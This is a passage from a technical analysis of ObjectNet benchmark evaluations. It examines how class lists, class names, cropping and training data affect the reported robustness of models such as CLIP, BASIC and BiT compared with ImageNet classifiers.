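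Limiting a model to 113 possible answers instead of 1,000 never turns a right answer into a wrong one, so it can raise the score but not lower it. The gain could be considerable on ObjectNet, because the photographs were taken in furnished homes and many of the background objects have their own ImageNet classes. The limit also affects estimates of how much of the accuracy drop has been recovered. If an older classifier chose among 1,000 answers and a newer model chooses among only 113, part of the newer model's improvement comes from the easier test.

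BASIC may have taken the harder version of the ObjectNet test, choosing among 1,000 class names instead of the 113 that appear in the photographs. Pham and colleagues list ObjectNet with 18,574 test images and 1,000 classes. They also list 1,000 classes for ImageNet-R, which contains pictures of only 200, so the figure may refer to the possible answers. If BASIC did choose among 1,000 names, its score would probably be higher with the shorter list.

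### Merging several ImageNet classes

ImageNet has no general "chair" class, only specific kinds such as folding chairs, rocking chairs and barber chairs, so the tester has to combine several ImageNet classes into one ObjectNet class. One method gives "chair" the highest score of any kind of chair, and another adds the scores together. If the highest chair score is 0.22, the chair scores add up to 0.30, and "bucket" scores 0.17, both methods give the answer "chair". If "bucket" scored 0.25 instead, taking the highest score would give "bucket", while adding the scores would still give "chair".

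According to Radford and colleagues, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) scored each target class by taking the highest score among the ImageNet classes matched to it. This works badly when those ImageNet classes cover only a small part of the target class. For example, YouTube-BB, a test set of video frames, has a "person" class, and the nearest ImageNet classes are baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. ObjectNet's overlap classes fit ImageNet much better because its creators chose them from household objects that both datasets contain.

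### Using ImageNet's or ObjectNet's class names

Testers don't need to merge classes for a zero-shot model, because they can just write "chair" as a class name. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP both ways. They first built one classifier from ImageNet's class names, merging its answers where necessary, and then built a separate classifier for each test set from that set's own names. The second method raised average effective robustness across seven test sets by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few of them. ObjectNet accuracy rose by 2.3 points, which they found curious because its classes were supposed to match ImageNet's closely.

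The wording may not account for all of the 2.3 points. A classifier built from ObjectNet's class names can only choose ObjectNet classes, so the second method may also have given the model fewer classes to choose from.

CLIP's published score of 72.3% seems to have been measured with ObjectNet's class names rather than ImageNet's. The linear probe trained on ImageNet scored 66.2% on ObjectNet, 3.8 points below the zero-shot classifier with ImageNet's names, which must therefore have scored 70.0%. Adding the 2.3 points gained by using ObjectNet's names gives exactly 72.3%. The YouTube-BB results support this explanation. With ImageNet's classes, the probe and the zero-shot classifier did about equally well on YouTube-BB, but the table of final scores lists them at 68.7% and 95.2% on one of the dataset's two measures. Only a change of class names could plausibly produce such a large difference.

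With ImageNet's class names, CLIP's accuracy drop is 76.2 − 70.0 = 6.2 points, so it recovers 85% of the 2019 drop (midpoint 42.5 points) instead of 91%. Its advantage over ResNet-101 on ObjectNet shrinks from 39.7 points to 37.4, or from 91% to 86% of ResNet-101's 43.6-point drop.

The choice of class names matters more when models have similar accuracy. Noisy Student, an ImageNet classifier that also learned from a large set of unlabelled pictures, scores 68.5% on ObjectNet in the same table. CLIP leads it by 3.8 points with ObjectNet's names and by 1.5 points with ImageNet's.

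Pham and colleagues write that they reused ImageNet's class names and phrasings when testing BASIC on ObjectNet, and they suspect that more specific ones would have improved the result. They give "chairs by [viewpoint]" as an example of a more specific name, but ObjectNet has no such class. The phrase looks like a column heading from the 2019 ObjectNet paper's illustration of chairs varying by rotation, background and viewpoint.

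It is also unclear whether BASIC's published 82.3% was obtained with ImageNet's class names. The appendix that describes those names gives BASIC a lead of 6.6 points over earlier models, but the main results give a lead of about 10. A 6.6-point lead over CLIP would put BASIC at 78.9%. Pham and colleagues also report two averages for BASIC's test results, 83.7% and 84.3%, and replacing 82.3% with 78.9% accounts for almost exactly that difference. The ObjectNet score therefore seems to have risen by 3.4 points between drafts while the other scores stayed the same. A better model would probably have raised the other scores too, so the more likely cause is a change in the ObjectNet test, perhaps a switch to ObjectNet's own class names. At 78.9%, BASIC's drop would be 6.8 points and its recovered share would be 84% instead of 92%.

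LiT uses CLIP's ImageNet class names and 80 prompt templates, but does not specify separate class names for ObjectNet. For another collection of 19 image tasks, it compares different class names, prompt templates and image preparation methods on 800 labelled images, then uses the best combination in the final test. The paper acknowledges that this is arguably no longer zero-shot.

### Resizing, cropping and the red border

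Most of these models need a square image of a fixed size, but ObjectNet's photographs vary in shape. If a photograph is 1,200 pixels wide and 900 high, the tester can squash it into a square, which keeps the whole picture but makes objects a quarter narrower, or cut a square from the middle. A common rule sets the sides of that square to 87.5% of the photograph's shorter side, here about 788 pixels, which discards 43% of the picture.

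Cropping probably helps with many ObjectNet photographs, since the object is usually near the centre and the crop makes it larger and removes some of the background. It could hurt when an object, such as a broom or a baseball bat, reaches across the whole picture. LiT cropped the centre for its main models but resized the whole image for the ones trained on public data, so even scores from the same paper can involve different preparation.

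Image size also varies, from 224 by 224 pixels for BASIC to 288 by 288 for LiT and 336 by 336 for the best CLIP model. Pham and colleagues knew that larger images would raise accuracy but preferred to use their computing resources for a larger model and batch size. For SigLIP 2, higher resolution also made the drop a little smaller.

Borji provides some evidence that the whole procedure can matter much more than this. The code for the 2019 test was not available, so Borji wrote a new version and ran it on the full photographs. The scores were lower than those of Barbu and colleagues, although three of the six networks were the same. Borji then tested the networks on the labelled objects alone, and they scored 10 to 15 points above the 2019 results for full photographs and 20 to 30 points above Borji's own. The two sets of full-photograph scores must therefore differ by about 10 points.

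Borji suggests that the 2019 team may have used test-time augmentation, in which a model classifies several altered copies of a picture (cropped, rotated or recoloured, for example) and the tester combines the predictions. Another possibility is that the team scaled the pixel values differently. Borji did not test either explanation, and small differences between versions of the same network could also contribute. The discrepancy is several times larger than CLIP's whole accuracy drop, so comparing an old score from one team with a new score from another is risky. The comparison between CLIP and ResNet-101 is safer because both scores come from the same paper.

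The red border around each photograph probably matters much less. Cropping the centre of the 1,200-by-900 photograph removes at least 56 pixels from every side, including the thin border. Squashing the whole photograph to 224 by 224 pixels without removing the border shrinks the border to half a pixel or less, leaving a faint red tint along the edges. The tint is the same for every class, so it doesn't help a model identify the object, but it could still cause errors if the model wasn't trained on images with such edges.

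### Classes that are easy to confuse

Some wrong answers are nearly right. While drawing boxes around the objects, Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, noted six groups of classes that are often confused:

- padlock and combination lock
- envelope and letter
- sandal, men's dress shoe and running shoe
- bath towel, full-sized towel, bed sheet, and dishrag or hand towel
- ruler, spatula, pen and match
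- T-shirt, dress, sweater, suit jacket and skirt

Many combination locks are padlocks, so both names can fit the same object, but ObjectNet accepts only one. Rulers and matches can look alike in a poor photograph. The random viewpoints make both problems worse. For example, a lock photographed from behind may show neither a keyhole nor a dial.

If two classes were indistinguishable, even a perfect classifier would have to guess between them and would get about half of their photographs wrong. With 113 classes of equal size, those errors would lower accuracy by 1/113, or 0.9 points. A group of *k* indistinguishable classes would lower it by (*k* − 1)/113, so the four kinds of towel and sheet would lower it by 2.7 points if nobody could tell them apart.

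If the classes within each of the six groups were indistinguishable and all were among the overlap classes, the maximum expected accuracy would fall by 14/113, or 12.4 points, to 87.6%. Perception Encoder scores 88.2%, so models can evidently distinguish at least some of these classes. The true ceiling is higher, but similar classes could still account for several of the remaining 11.8 points of error.

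Top-5 accuracy largely avoids the problem, since a model can name both kinds of lock. Another solution is to accept every label that fits a picture, as the corrected ReaL labels do for ImageNet. ObjectNet had no such labels when Borji examined it, and correcting only the ImageNet labels makes the comparison misleading. For example, SigLIP 2's half-point drop with the ReaL labels is probably too large, because corrected ObjectNet labels would also raise its ObjectNet score.

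### Comparing different sets of ImageNet classes

The drops calculated for CLIP and later models, unlike those of 2019, subtract a 113-class ObjectNet score from a 1,000-class ImageNet score. If *I*₁₁₃ and *I*₁₀₀₀ are a model's ImageNet accuracies on the two sets of classes, and *O*₁₁₃ is its ObjectNet accuracy, then

*I*₁₁₃ − *O*₁₁₃ = (*I*₁₀₀₀ − *O*₁₁₃) + (*I*₁₁₃ − *I*₁₀₀₀)

The left side is the drop calculated as in 2019, and the first bracket is the drop as calculated for later models, which is 3.9 points for CLIP. The second bracket corrects for the difference in classes. Barbu and colleagues found the overlap classes slightly harder than average for 2019 classifiers, which would make the correction slightly negative and CLIP's true drop slightly smaller than 3.9 points.

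There are two reasons to expect the opposite for CLIP. First, Radford and colleagues report that it is poor at some fine distinctions, such as between flower species or car models. ImageNet's full list requires many fine distinctions, and the overlap classes probably require fewer because they are household objects. Second, a tester who lets CLIP choose among only 113 names on ObjectNet should do the same on ImageNet, and the shorter list would raise its ImageNet accuracy.

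Radford and colleagues' table of individual scores gives ImageNet accuracy only for all 1,000 classes, and the main results for BASIC also list the 1,000-class ImageNet score alongside ObjectNet accuracy. These figures are not enough to calculate the correction for either model.

Each point of correction changes the recovered share by about 2.4 percentage points. If CLIP scored 82.3% on ImageNet's pictures of the overlap classes, its drop would be 10 points and its recovered share 76%. A similar correction could explain why SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder appear to do better on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. They would show an ordinary drop if they scored above about 88% on ImageNet's pictures of the overlap classes, which is plausible for models that score 85% on all 1,000 classes.

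CLIP's advantage over ResNet-101 on ObjectNet is more certain. It is 37 to 40 points, depending on the class names. Both scores come from ObjectNet photographs, so the ImageNet classes affect only the choice of ResNet-101 for the comparison and the size of the drop that CLIP has to recover.

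## Experiments that crop the image to the object

Changing class names or image sizes moves ObjectNet scores by a few points. Borji thought a bigger problem with the 2019 test was that it showed whole scenes to networks made for naming single objects. To measure the effect, Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs in the overlap classes and ran six ImageNet-trained networks on the cropped images. Accuracy rose but stayed well below the networks' ImageNet accuracy.

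### Several objects and one label

ImageNet pictures often show one object close up. An ObjectNet photograph labelled "teapot" may also show a lamp, a bed and some shoes, and a model that names one of those instead is marked wrong. Borji also argued that clutter itself makes recognition harder, because a network that sees the whole scene has to cope with every combination of the object's position and its surroundings.

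At first, nobody measured how cluttered ObjectNet's images are. Barbu and colleagues wrote that many of the backgrounds are "not particularly cluttered". Borji thought they looked more cluttered than ImageNet's, but acknowledged that this was only an impression and that many ImageNet pictures also show several objects.

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, counted objects with OWL-ViT, a program that searches a picture for anything on a list of names. They gave it 1,203 names and compared only the classes that ObjectNet and ImageNet share. It found slightly more objects in ObjectNet on average. The p-value (the probability of getting at least this large a difference by chance) was 0.018, which is weak evidence for a comparison of thousands of pictures. If the researchers used all the pictures in the shared classes, this p-value implies that a random ObjectNet photograph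 has about a 51% chance of containing more detected objects than a random ImageNet picture, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if there were no difference. For ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong, the same test gave a p-value with more than 200 zeros after the decimal point.

OWL-ViT may miss objects in dim phone pictures, so its count is not conclusive, but it gives little support to the idea that ObjectNet is much more crowded than ImageNet. Taesiri and colleagues nevertheless call clutter a major reason for mistakes on ObjectNet, largely because zooming in helps the older networks.

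### Five guesses or several correct labels

Top-5 accuracy partly allows for other objects, but a single chair in the background can take up three of the five guesses as a folding chair, a rocking chair and a barber chair. Borji also complained that five guesses don't address the extra variation in a crowded scene. The 2019 results are also evidence against other objects being the main cause of the drop. If networks had mostly been naming the wrong object in the picture, the correct label should often have been among their five guesses, but the drop was about as large for top-5 accuracy as for top-1.

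Multi-label scoring would accept the name of any object in the picture. In Taesiri and colleagues' tests, the multi-label ReaL annotations raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 82.6% and CLIP's from 75.0% to 80.7%. If both datasets had similar labels, the drop would shrink only if ObjectNet accuracy rose by more than ImageNet accuracy did, which was about seven points for ResNet-50 and six for CLIP.

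ImageNet-trained models score 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of that drop to ImageNetV2's higher share of pictures with more than one valid label. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) gives ImageNet's validation pictures several labels each, draws a box around each visible object and tests models on the cropped objects. There seems to be no equivalent for ObjectNet.

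Multi-label scoring would also make ObjectNet a weaker test. A network that recognised the upright lamp but missed the upside-down teapot would be scored as correct, although the teapot is the object whose position the researchers randomised. Cropping avoids this problem because "teapot" remains the only correct answer.

### Borji's crops and the two baselines

Each of Borji's boxes covers every object of the labelled class, so chairs around a table share one large box. The six networks were AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152, Inception-v3 and MNASNet. Borji (2021) reports that the boxes raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points over the same code's scores for full photographs, but by only 10 to 15 points over the 2019 scores.

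Accuracy on bananas rose even more, from 26.9% with full photographs to 70.3% with crops, making them the second-easiest class. Safety pins were the easiest class for almost every network, with or without cropping. Their photographs typically show a single pin, often in someone's hand.

The gain of 10 to 15 points is more believable than the larger one, because other teams' scores on full photographs are close to those of 2019. ResNet-152 scored 29% in 2019, while Radford and colleagues got 32.6% for ResNet-101 and Taesiri and colleagues got 36.2% for ResNet-50. Borji's scores on the crops, however, look normal. HyperAI's leaderboard for the cropped test, *Image Classification On Objectnet Bounding*, lists a top-5 accuracy of 61.5% for Borji's ResNet-152. A similar Google network, also trained only on ImageNet, scores 61.1% on the same crops. Borji's baseline on full photographs was therefore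 probably too low, which would have exaggerated the gain.

Tests on the "full image" may not all use the same part of the photograph. According to Taesiri and colleagues, ObjectNet's pictures have the tall shape of phone photographs, with sides in a ratio of 2:3 or 9:16. The standard "full image" test uses only a central square, which covers 51% of a 2:3 photograph and 43% of a 9:16 one. If Borji's code instead squeezed the whole photograph into the model's input, the objects would have been smaller, which would explain some of the low baseline.

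Borji estimated that a gap of at least 15 points would remain between ImageNet and ObjectNet even with crops. The estimate is deliberately generous, adding the largest gain from Borji's own code (30 points) to the higher scores of 2019. Subtracting the measured gain of 10 to 15 points from the original drop of 40 to 45 leaves 25 to 35 points. By this calculation, cropping recovers roughly a quarter to a third of the drop.

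### Other effects of a crop

A crop removes other objects, but it also makes the target larger. Suppose a banana's box is 40% as wide and 40% as high as the network's 224-by-224-pixel input, or about 90 by 90 pixels. Cropping to the box and enlarging it to fill the input gives the banana more than six times as many pixels. Borji's description suggests that the banana photographs, like those of safety pins, often show one object in a person's hand. If so, the extra size may matter more than the removal of other objects.

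Apart from clutter, the apparent size of objects also matters to ImageNet-trained networks. Their training usually cuts a random piece out of each picture and enlarges it, so objects look bigger during training than in the test. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) mentions this mismatch and notes that researchers commonly compensate by enlarging the test images a little. Cropping a test image to the object enlarges the object more.

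Centring the object probably matters less, because most of the objects are already near the centre, as Barbu and colleagues said. Taesiri and colleagues divided each photograph into a grid of nine cells and cut out views at various scales around the middle of each cell. For each cell, they counted how often ResNet-50 classified at least one view correctly. On ObjectNet, that rate was about 23 points higher for the central cell than for the worst outer cell, compared with 1 to 5 points higher on ImageNet and most of the other datasets.

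The crop also removes most of the room, which is one of the three factors ObjectNet controls. If a network fails to recognise a toaster because it is in a bathroom, but succeeds after the crop, the crop has removed part of what the test was designed to measure. It would be wrong to count that gain as correcting a flaw in the test.

Borji also did not crop the ImageNet pictures to match. Taesiri and colleagues blanked out everything outside the object boxes in ImageNet, which removes the surroundings but leaves the object's size unchanged. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 68.0%, while CLIP's fell only from 75.0% to 74.5%. ImageNet-trained networks evidently use the surroundings when these are typical, as expected given the pictures they learned from. The blank areas are themselves unusual and may have caused some of ResNet-50's loss. Even so, Borji's comparison does not isolate the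 effect of clutter, because it removes the background from only one of the two datasets.

To investigate the cause further, Borji took 1,000 pictures from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. Each picture had one object, from one of ten classes. Borji trained one copy of a small network, ResNet-18, on the full pictures, another on the pictures cropped to the object's bounding box, and a third on the object cut out against a dark background. Accuracy rose each time more of the surroundings were removed. Unfamiliar framing can't explain this result, because each network was tested on the same kind of picture it was trained on. But the experiment used only 70 training pictures and 30 test pictures per class, and Borji acknowledges in conference slides that the finding needs checking on a larger scale.

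### Crops and larger training sets

The best evidence on whether cropping and pretraining fix the same mistakes comes from BiT, a family of image classifiers from Google. Kolesnikov and colleagues trained the same network designs on three labelled image datasets. BiT-S used 1.28 million ImageNet images, BiT-M used the 14.2 million in the full ImageNet database, and BiT-L used about 300 million from a private Google dataset. They tested the networks on the ObjectNet classes that overlap with ImageNet, first with the usual central crop and then with images cropped to Borji's boxes. The table gives the results for the largest design, in per cent.

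| Model | Top-1, central square | Top-1, object crop | Gain | Top-5, central square | Top-5, object crop | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-S | 36.0 | 41.6 | 5.6 | 57.0 | 64.4 | 7.4 |
| BiT-M | 47.0 | 52.8 | 5.8 | 69.0 | 76.0 | 7.0 |
| BiT-L | 58.7 | 63.8 | 5.1 | 80.0 | 85.1 | 5.1 |

Cropping raised top-1 accuracy by 5 to 6 points, about half of Borji's lower figure. Smaller BiT networks gained between 4 and 7 points. One of them appears to lose accuracy on cropped images, but its score on uncropped images is probably a misprint, because it is identical to that of a much wider network. If these figures are typical, cropping recovers about 13% of the 2019 drop, rather than a quarter or a third.

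Top-5 accuracy rose at least as much as top-1. For at least 7.4% of the photographs, BiT-S ranked the right class among its top five predictions only after the image was cropped. Its error on those full images was therefore larger than ranking a neighbouring object first and the labelled one second. Either the target must have been hard for the model to recognise in the scene, or several wrong classes must have pushed it out of the top five.

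Cropping the images raises BiT-S's accuracy by 5.6 points, and the larger training set raises it by 22.7 points without cropping. Together they add 27.8 points, so cropping still adds 5.1 points when the model is trained on the larger set. The two therefore seem to fix mostly different mistakes.

These averages can't prove it, because some photographs may need both a crop and a better network. If 3% do, they would add 3 points to the combined gain and offset an equal amount of overlap, so the mistakes that either change could fix on its own would make up 3.5% of the photographs instead of 0.5%. Crops can also turn right answers into wrong ones, which the averages don't show either.

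More training data raises accuracy by almost as much with crops (22.2 points) as without (22.7). Cropping removes most of the clutter, so a better ability to ignore clutter can't account for much of BiT-L's improvement. CLIP's best model scores 70.0% or 72.3% on uncropped photographs, depending on the class names used, while BiT-L scores 63.8% even on cropped ones.

### Zoom and crop tests of CLIP

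Taesiri and colleagues enlarged ObjectNet photographs by various amounts and kept the central 224-pixel square. The ImageNet-trained networks became more accurate as the zoom increased, but CLIP was most accurate at the standard setting and became less accurate with more or less zoom. The researchers suggest that CLIP already focuses on the relevant part of the picture, so zooming in only removes useful context.

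A simpler explanation is that CLIP's training may have included fewer very large objects, because it used random square crops of resized images without the strong enlargement that is usual for ImageNet networks. A central zoom can also cut off the ends of long objects, which a crop to a box around the object would not do. The experiment therefore doesn't show that CLIP would do worse on Borji's crops.

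*Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping* (Saranrittichai, Munoz and colleagues, 2023) tested crops that follow the object, though on ImageNet pictures and bird photographs instead of ObjectNet. The method takes CLIP's top five classes for an image and uses OWL-ViT to find a box for each. It slightly widens the highest-scoring box, because very tight crops worked less well, then reruns CLIP on the crop to choose among the five classes.

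Cropping to the object made almost no difference on 12,419 ImageNet pictures. The accuracy of the largest CLIP model tested went from 75.2% to 75.0%. On the 2,334 pictures in which the object covers at most a fifth of the area, the same model improved from 64.8% to 66.0%. Gains on these pictures ranged from 0.9 to 2.9 points across all the models and two kinds of text prompt. The largest model's accuracy was about ten points lower on small objects than on average, and cropping recovered only about one of those points. The method can't help when the right class is missing from CLIP's top five predictions. The detector also sometimes picks the wrong box, so hand-drawn boxes might do better.

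*The Bare Necessities* (2024), a study of how robots can label the objects around them, also found that removing the background helped CLIP little. Blanking out everything except the object made CLIP no more accurate than changing the size of the crop did. The test scenes contained only a few dozen objects each, so the study could have missed small effects.

Taesiri and colleagues also tested how accurate networks could be with the best possible framing. They prepared 324 views of each photograph, using 36 scales and nine positions, and selected the 36 most useful. They counted a photograph as correct if a network classified it correctly in any of these views.

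| Network | Dataset | Standard view | Best of 36 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.8 | 94.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 36.2 | 69.6 |
| CLIP | ImageNet | 75.0 | 94.2 |
| CLIP | ObjectNet | 66.3 | 89.6 |

These figures overstate real accuracy, because picking the right view requires knowing the answer. Luck also inflates them, especially on ObjectNet. Random guessing among 113 classes would be right at least once in 36 tries for about 27% of photographs, compared with 3.5% for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Even with this advantage, ResNet-50 remains 25 points worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. This gap is smaller than the 40 points for standard views, mainly because the ImageNet score has little room left to rise. Measured as a ratio of odds, the gap grows from 5.5 to 7.4, so poor framing can't be the main reason ResNet-50 does badly on ObjectNet.

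CLIP classifies 93.1% of the photographs correctly in at least one of the 324 views. It misclassifies the other 6.9% in every view, and these make up about a fifth of its errors in the standard view. Many of the remaining four-fifths may be lucky guesses, since random guessing would get about 94% of the photographs right at least once in 324 tries.

Nobody seems to have published a score for CLIP or any similar model on images cropped to Borji's boxes. HyperAI's leaderboard lists only ResNet-152 and three BiT models. It is therefore unknown how many of CLIP's remaining mistakes cropping would fix, or how many photographs CLIP already gets right uncropped that ResNet-152 gets right only after cropping. Average scores would not be enough to answer these questions, because CLIP's answers can change with very small differences in framing. When Saranrittichai and colleagues gave a small CLIP model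 ten random crops of each picture, all at least 90% of the original width, it changed its answer at least once for about 40% of the pictures. A proper test would run CLIP and ResNet-152 on every photograph, both cropped and uncropped, and compare their answers picture by picture.

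## Training experiments on where the improvement comes from

CLIP differed from the classifiers of 2019 in several ways at once. It learned from more pictures, which came from a different source and had captions instead of class labels. Its zero-shot classifier never trained on ImageNet, and the best CLIP model was also large. Researchers have since varied these factors separately, and their results suggest that the improvement comes mainly from the training pictures and, on ObjectNet in particular, from the size of the model. Captions seem to help mostly by making it easy to collect varied pictures.

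### Effective robustness

To measure effective robustness, researchers first need to predict a model's ObjectNet accuracy from its ImageNet accuracy. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Rohan Taori and colleagues did this by fitting a line to the logit-transformed accuracies of 78 ordinary ImageNet classifiers, using ImageNet's pictures of the same classes:

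β(*x*) = expit(*w* · logit(*x*) + *b*)

Here *x* is the ImageNet accuracy, β(*x*) is the expected ObjectNet accuracy, and *w* and *b* are the slope and intercept of the line. The function expit converts a logit back into an accuracy. If a model's actual ObjectNet accuracy is *y*, its effective robustness is *y* − β(*x*).

Suppose *w* is 1 and *b* is −1.9, which roughly fits ResNet-101. A model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet has a logit of 1.39. Subtracting 1.9 gives −0.51, which corresponds to an expected ObjectNet accuracy of 37%. If the model scores 50% on ObjectNet, its effective robustness is 13 points. A model with 90% on ImageNet has an expected ObjectNet accuracy of 57%. If it scores 57%, its effective robustness is zero, even though it beats the first model on ObjectNet by 7 points.

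The line accounts for about 95% of the variation in ObjectNet accuracy among the 78 classifiers. Of the methods Taori and colleagues examined, only training on larger and more varied datasets raised effective robustness on several test sets, and the gains were small and uneven. One network trained on 300 million of Google's labelled images showed no gain.

The same researchers also trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, as small as one thirty-second. Accuracy fell, but the networks stayed on the same line, at least for ImageNetV2. Adding more images of the same kind seems to move a model along the line, not above it. But all of these training sets were smaller than ImageNet, and the researchers noted that size might start to matter only in sets larger than ImageNet.

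### A classifier trained on ImageNet's labels

Training on ImageNet removed only a small part of CLIP's improvement on ObjectNet. Compared with zero-shot CLIP, the linear probe that Radford and colleagues trained on ImageNet scored 9.2 points higher on ImageNet, at 85.4%, and 3.8 points lower on ObjectNet, at 66.2%. The ObjectNet score is still about twice ResNet-101's 32.6%, which suggests that the lack of ImageNet training is not the only reason zero-shot CLIP did well on ObjectNet.

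With ImageNet's class names, zero-shot CLIP scores 37.4 points higher than ResNet-101 on ObjectNet. The probe on CLIP's frozen encoder still scores 33.6 points higher than ResNet-101, so most of the improvement must come from the encoder.

Effective robustness falls much more than accuracy. On the slope-one line through ResNet-101's scores, a model with 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet is expected to score 47% on ObjectNet. The probe's effective robustness is therefore about 19 points, compared with 37 for the zero-shot classifier. Most of that fall comes from the higher expected accuracy.

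The probe may have learned shortcuts, meaning patterns that help on ImageNet's images but fail elsewhere. The results on other test sets fit this explanation. The probe improved on ImageNetV2, whose creators followed ImageNet's collection method, but lost 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch and 1.9 on ImageNet-A.

However, other ImageNet-specific knowledge could produce much the same pattern. The probe could have learned to distinguish similar dog breeds, or which of two overlapping class names ImageNet's labellers preferred. Such knowledge isn't a shortcut, but it doesn't help much with household objects. The 9.2-point gain covers all 1,000 classes, so we can't tell from it how much the probe improved on the 113 classes shared with ObjectNet. The loss on ObjectNet is harder to explain this way, because learning to distinguish dog breeds should not make a model worse at recognising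 chairs.

A probe trained on 16 labelled ImageNet pictures per class matches zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but is less accurate on average under distribution shift. Effective robustness declines further as the number of training pictures grows.

Adding ImageNet's pictures to the pretraining data has a similar result. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, trained small CLIP models on about 200 million web pictures, with and without ImageNet's training pictures, which were captioned with only their class names. Adding the ImageNet pictures raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.1% to 68.7%, while ObjectNet accuracy went from 44.8% to 44.0%. ImageNet training thus adds little or nothing on ObjectNet once a model has learned from web pictures, but it doesn't remove what the model learned from them.

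### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

A linear probe changes only the last step of classification. Fine-tuning can change every parameter in the image encoder, so it could do more damage. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, tested this on the best CLIP model. They also tried a remedy called WiSE-FT, which averages the parameters of the model before and after fine-tuning:

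θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Here θ₀ stands for the zero-shot model's parameters, θ₁ for the fine-tuned model's, and α for the weight given to fine-tuning. The table shows top-1 accuracies in per cent. ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 classes, and ObjectNet scores use ImageNet's class names.

| Version of the best CLIP model | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 69.1 |
| Linear probe | 85.2 | 67.2 |
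| All image-encoder parameters fine-tuned | 86.2 | 63.3 |
| Average of zero-shot and linear probe (α = 0.5) | 83.7 | 70.7 |
| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned (α = 0.5) | 86.8 | 71.1 |

Full fine-tuning lowers ObjectNet accuracy by 5.8 points, about three times the 1.9 points lost with the probe in the same table. Radford and colleagues found a probe loss twice as large, so the size of that loss depends on how researchers train the probe. In both cases, a large gain on ImageNet brings no gain on ObjectNet.

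Averaging the parameters of the zero-shot and fully fine-tuned models removes the trade-off between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy. The averaged model is more accurate on ImageNet than the fine-tuned model and more accurate on ObjectNet than the zero-shot model. Averaging two unrelated networks normally produces one that does no better than chance, but it works here because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model's parameters and changes them fairly little.

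The zero-shot and linear-probe versions also make different mistakes. When they disagree about a photograph, the average of their predictions agrees more often with the zero-shot classifier on ObjectNet and with the probe on ImageNet. Each version tends to be more confident on the kind of picture it classifies better.

*Model soups* (2022) averages the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one model. The averaged model is often more accurate than the best single version and takes no more computation to run.

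Averaging raises ObjectNet accuracy by only 2.0 points over the zero-shot model. It preserves what CLIP learned in pretraining but can't explain why CLIP was so far ahead of ResNet-101. A fine-tuned model's ObjectNet score may also be a poor measure of its pretraining. In tests on a smaller CLIP model, Wortsman and colleagues found that two learning rates could produce models 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart under distribution shift.

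### Captions and pictures

To separate the effect of captions from the effect of different pictures, researchers need a set of pictures with both captions and class labels. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues built one from ImageNet in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). Many of ImageNet's pictures come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. For 94% of these pictures, the text includes the name of the ImageNet class.

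They then trained one network on the captions, using CLIP's method, and another on the class labels, with the same images and the same kind of image encoder. If captions made CLIP robust, the caption-trained network should have had higher effective robustness, but both followed roughly the same trend. The best caption-trained network scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 9.1% on ObjectNet.

There might have been too few captions to teach a text encoder much. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP model, which had already learned from 400 million image-text pairs. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

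Another experiment used YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs on which CLIP-style training raises effective robustness. The researchers started with a network that had learned from 14.8 million of the pictures without their captions, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The classifier had no text encoder, but it still relied on language to some extent because its labels came from captions.

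Fang and colleagues also tested the effects of prompt wording and contrastive training. More than a hundred prompt variations, some with random words around the class name, did not meaningfully improve effective robustness. Three contrastive methods trained only on ImageNet's images improved it little or not at all. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its varied training images.

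The low accuracy of these networks weakens the experiments. When a network's accuracy on ObjectNet is only 9.1%, there is little room for a difference to appear. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that such experiments were done "in the low accuracy regime" and calls the cause of CLIP's robustness "still an open question".

Results from more accurate models also support the conclusion that a model can recover much of the drop without learning from captions. BiT gained 22.7 points on ObjectNet from a larger set of labelled images, and DINOv3 reached 79.0% after pretraining on images alone. These results don't rule out some extra benefit from captions.

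### Effective robustness with different training data

Comparing CLIP with ImageNet classifiers may also be unfair to the classifiers. ImageNet tests these classifiers on pictures like those they learned from. A CLIP model learned from a different source, so its ImageNet score may understate its ability and make its ObjectNet score look better than expected.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that which models seem more robust can depend on the test set used as the reference for accuracy. Models trained on YFCC seemed more robust on ImageNetV2 than models trained on ImageNet when the reference was ImageNet accuracy, but less robust when it was accuracy on YFCC pictures.

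Their solution is to predict accuracy under distribution shift from both references. If *x* is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and *z* its accuracy on pictures from the web dataset, the expected accuracy is

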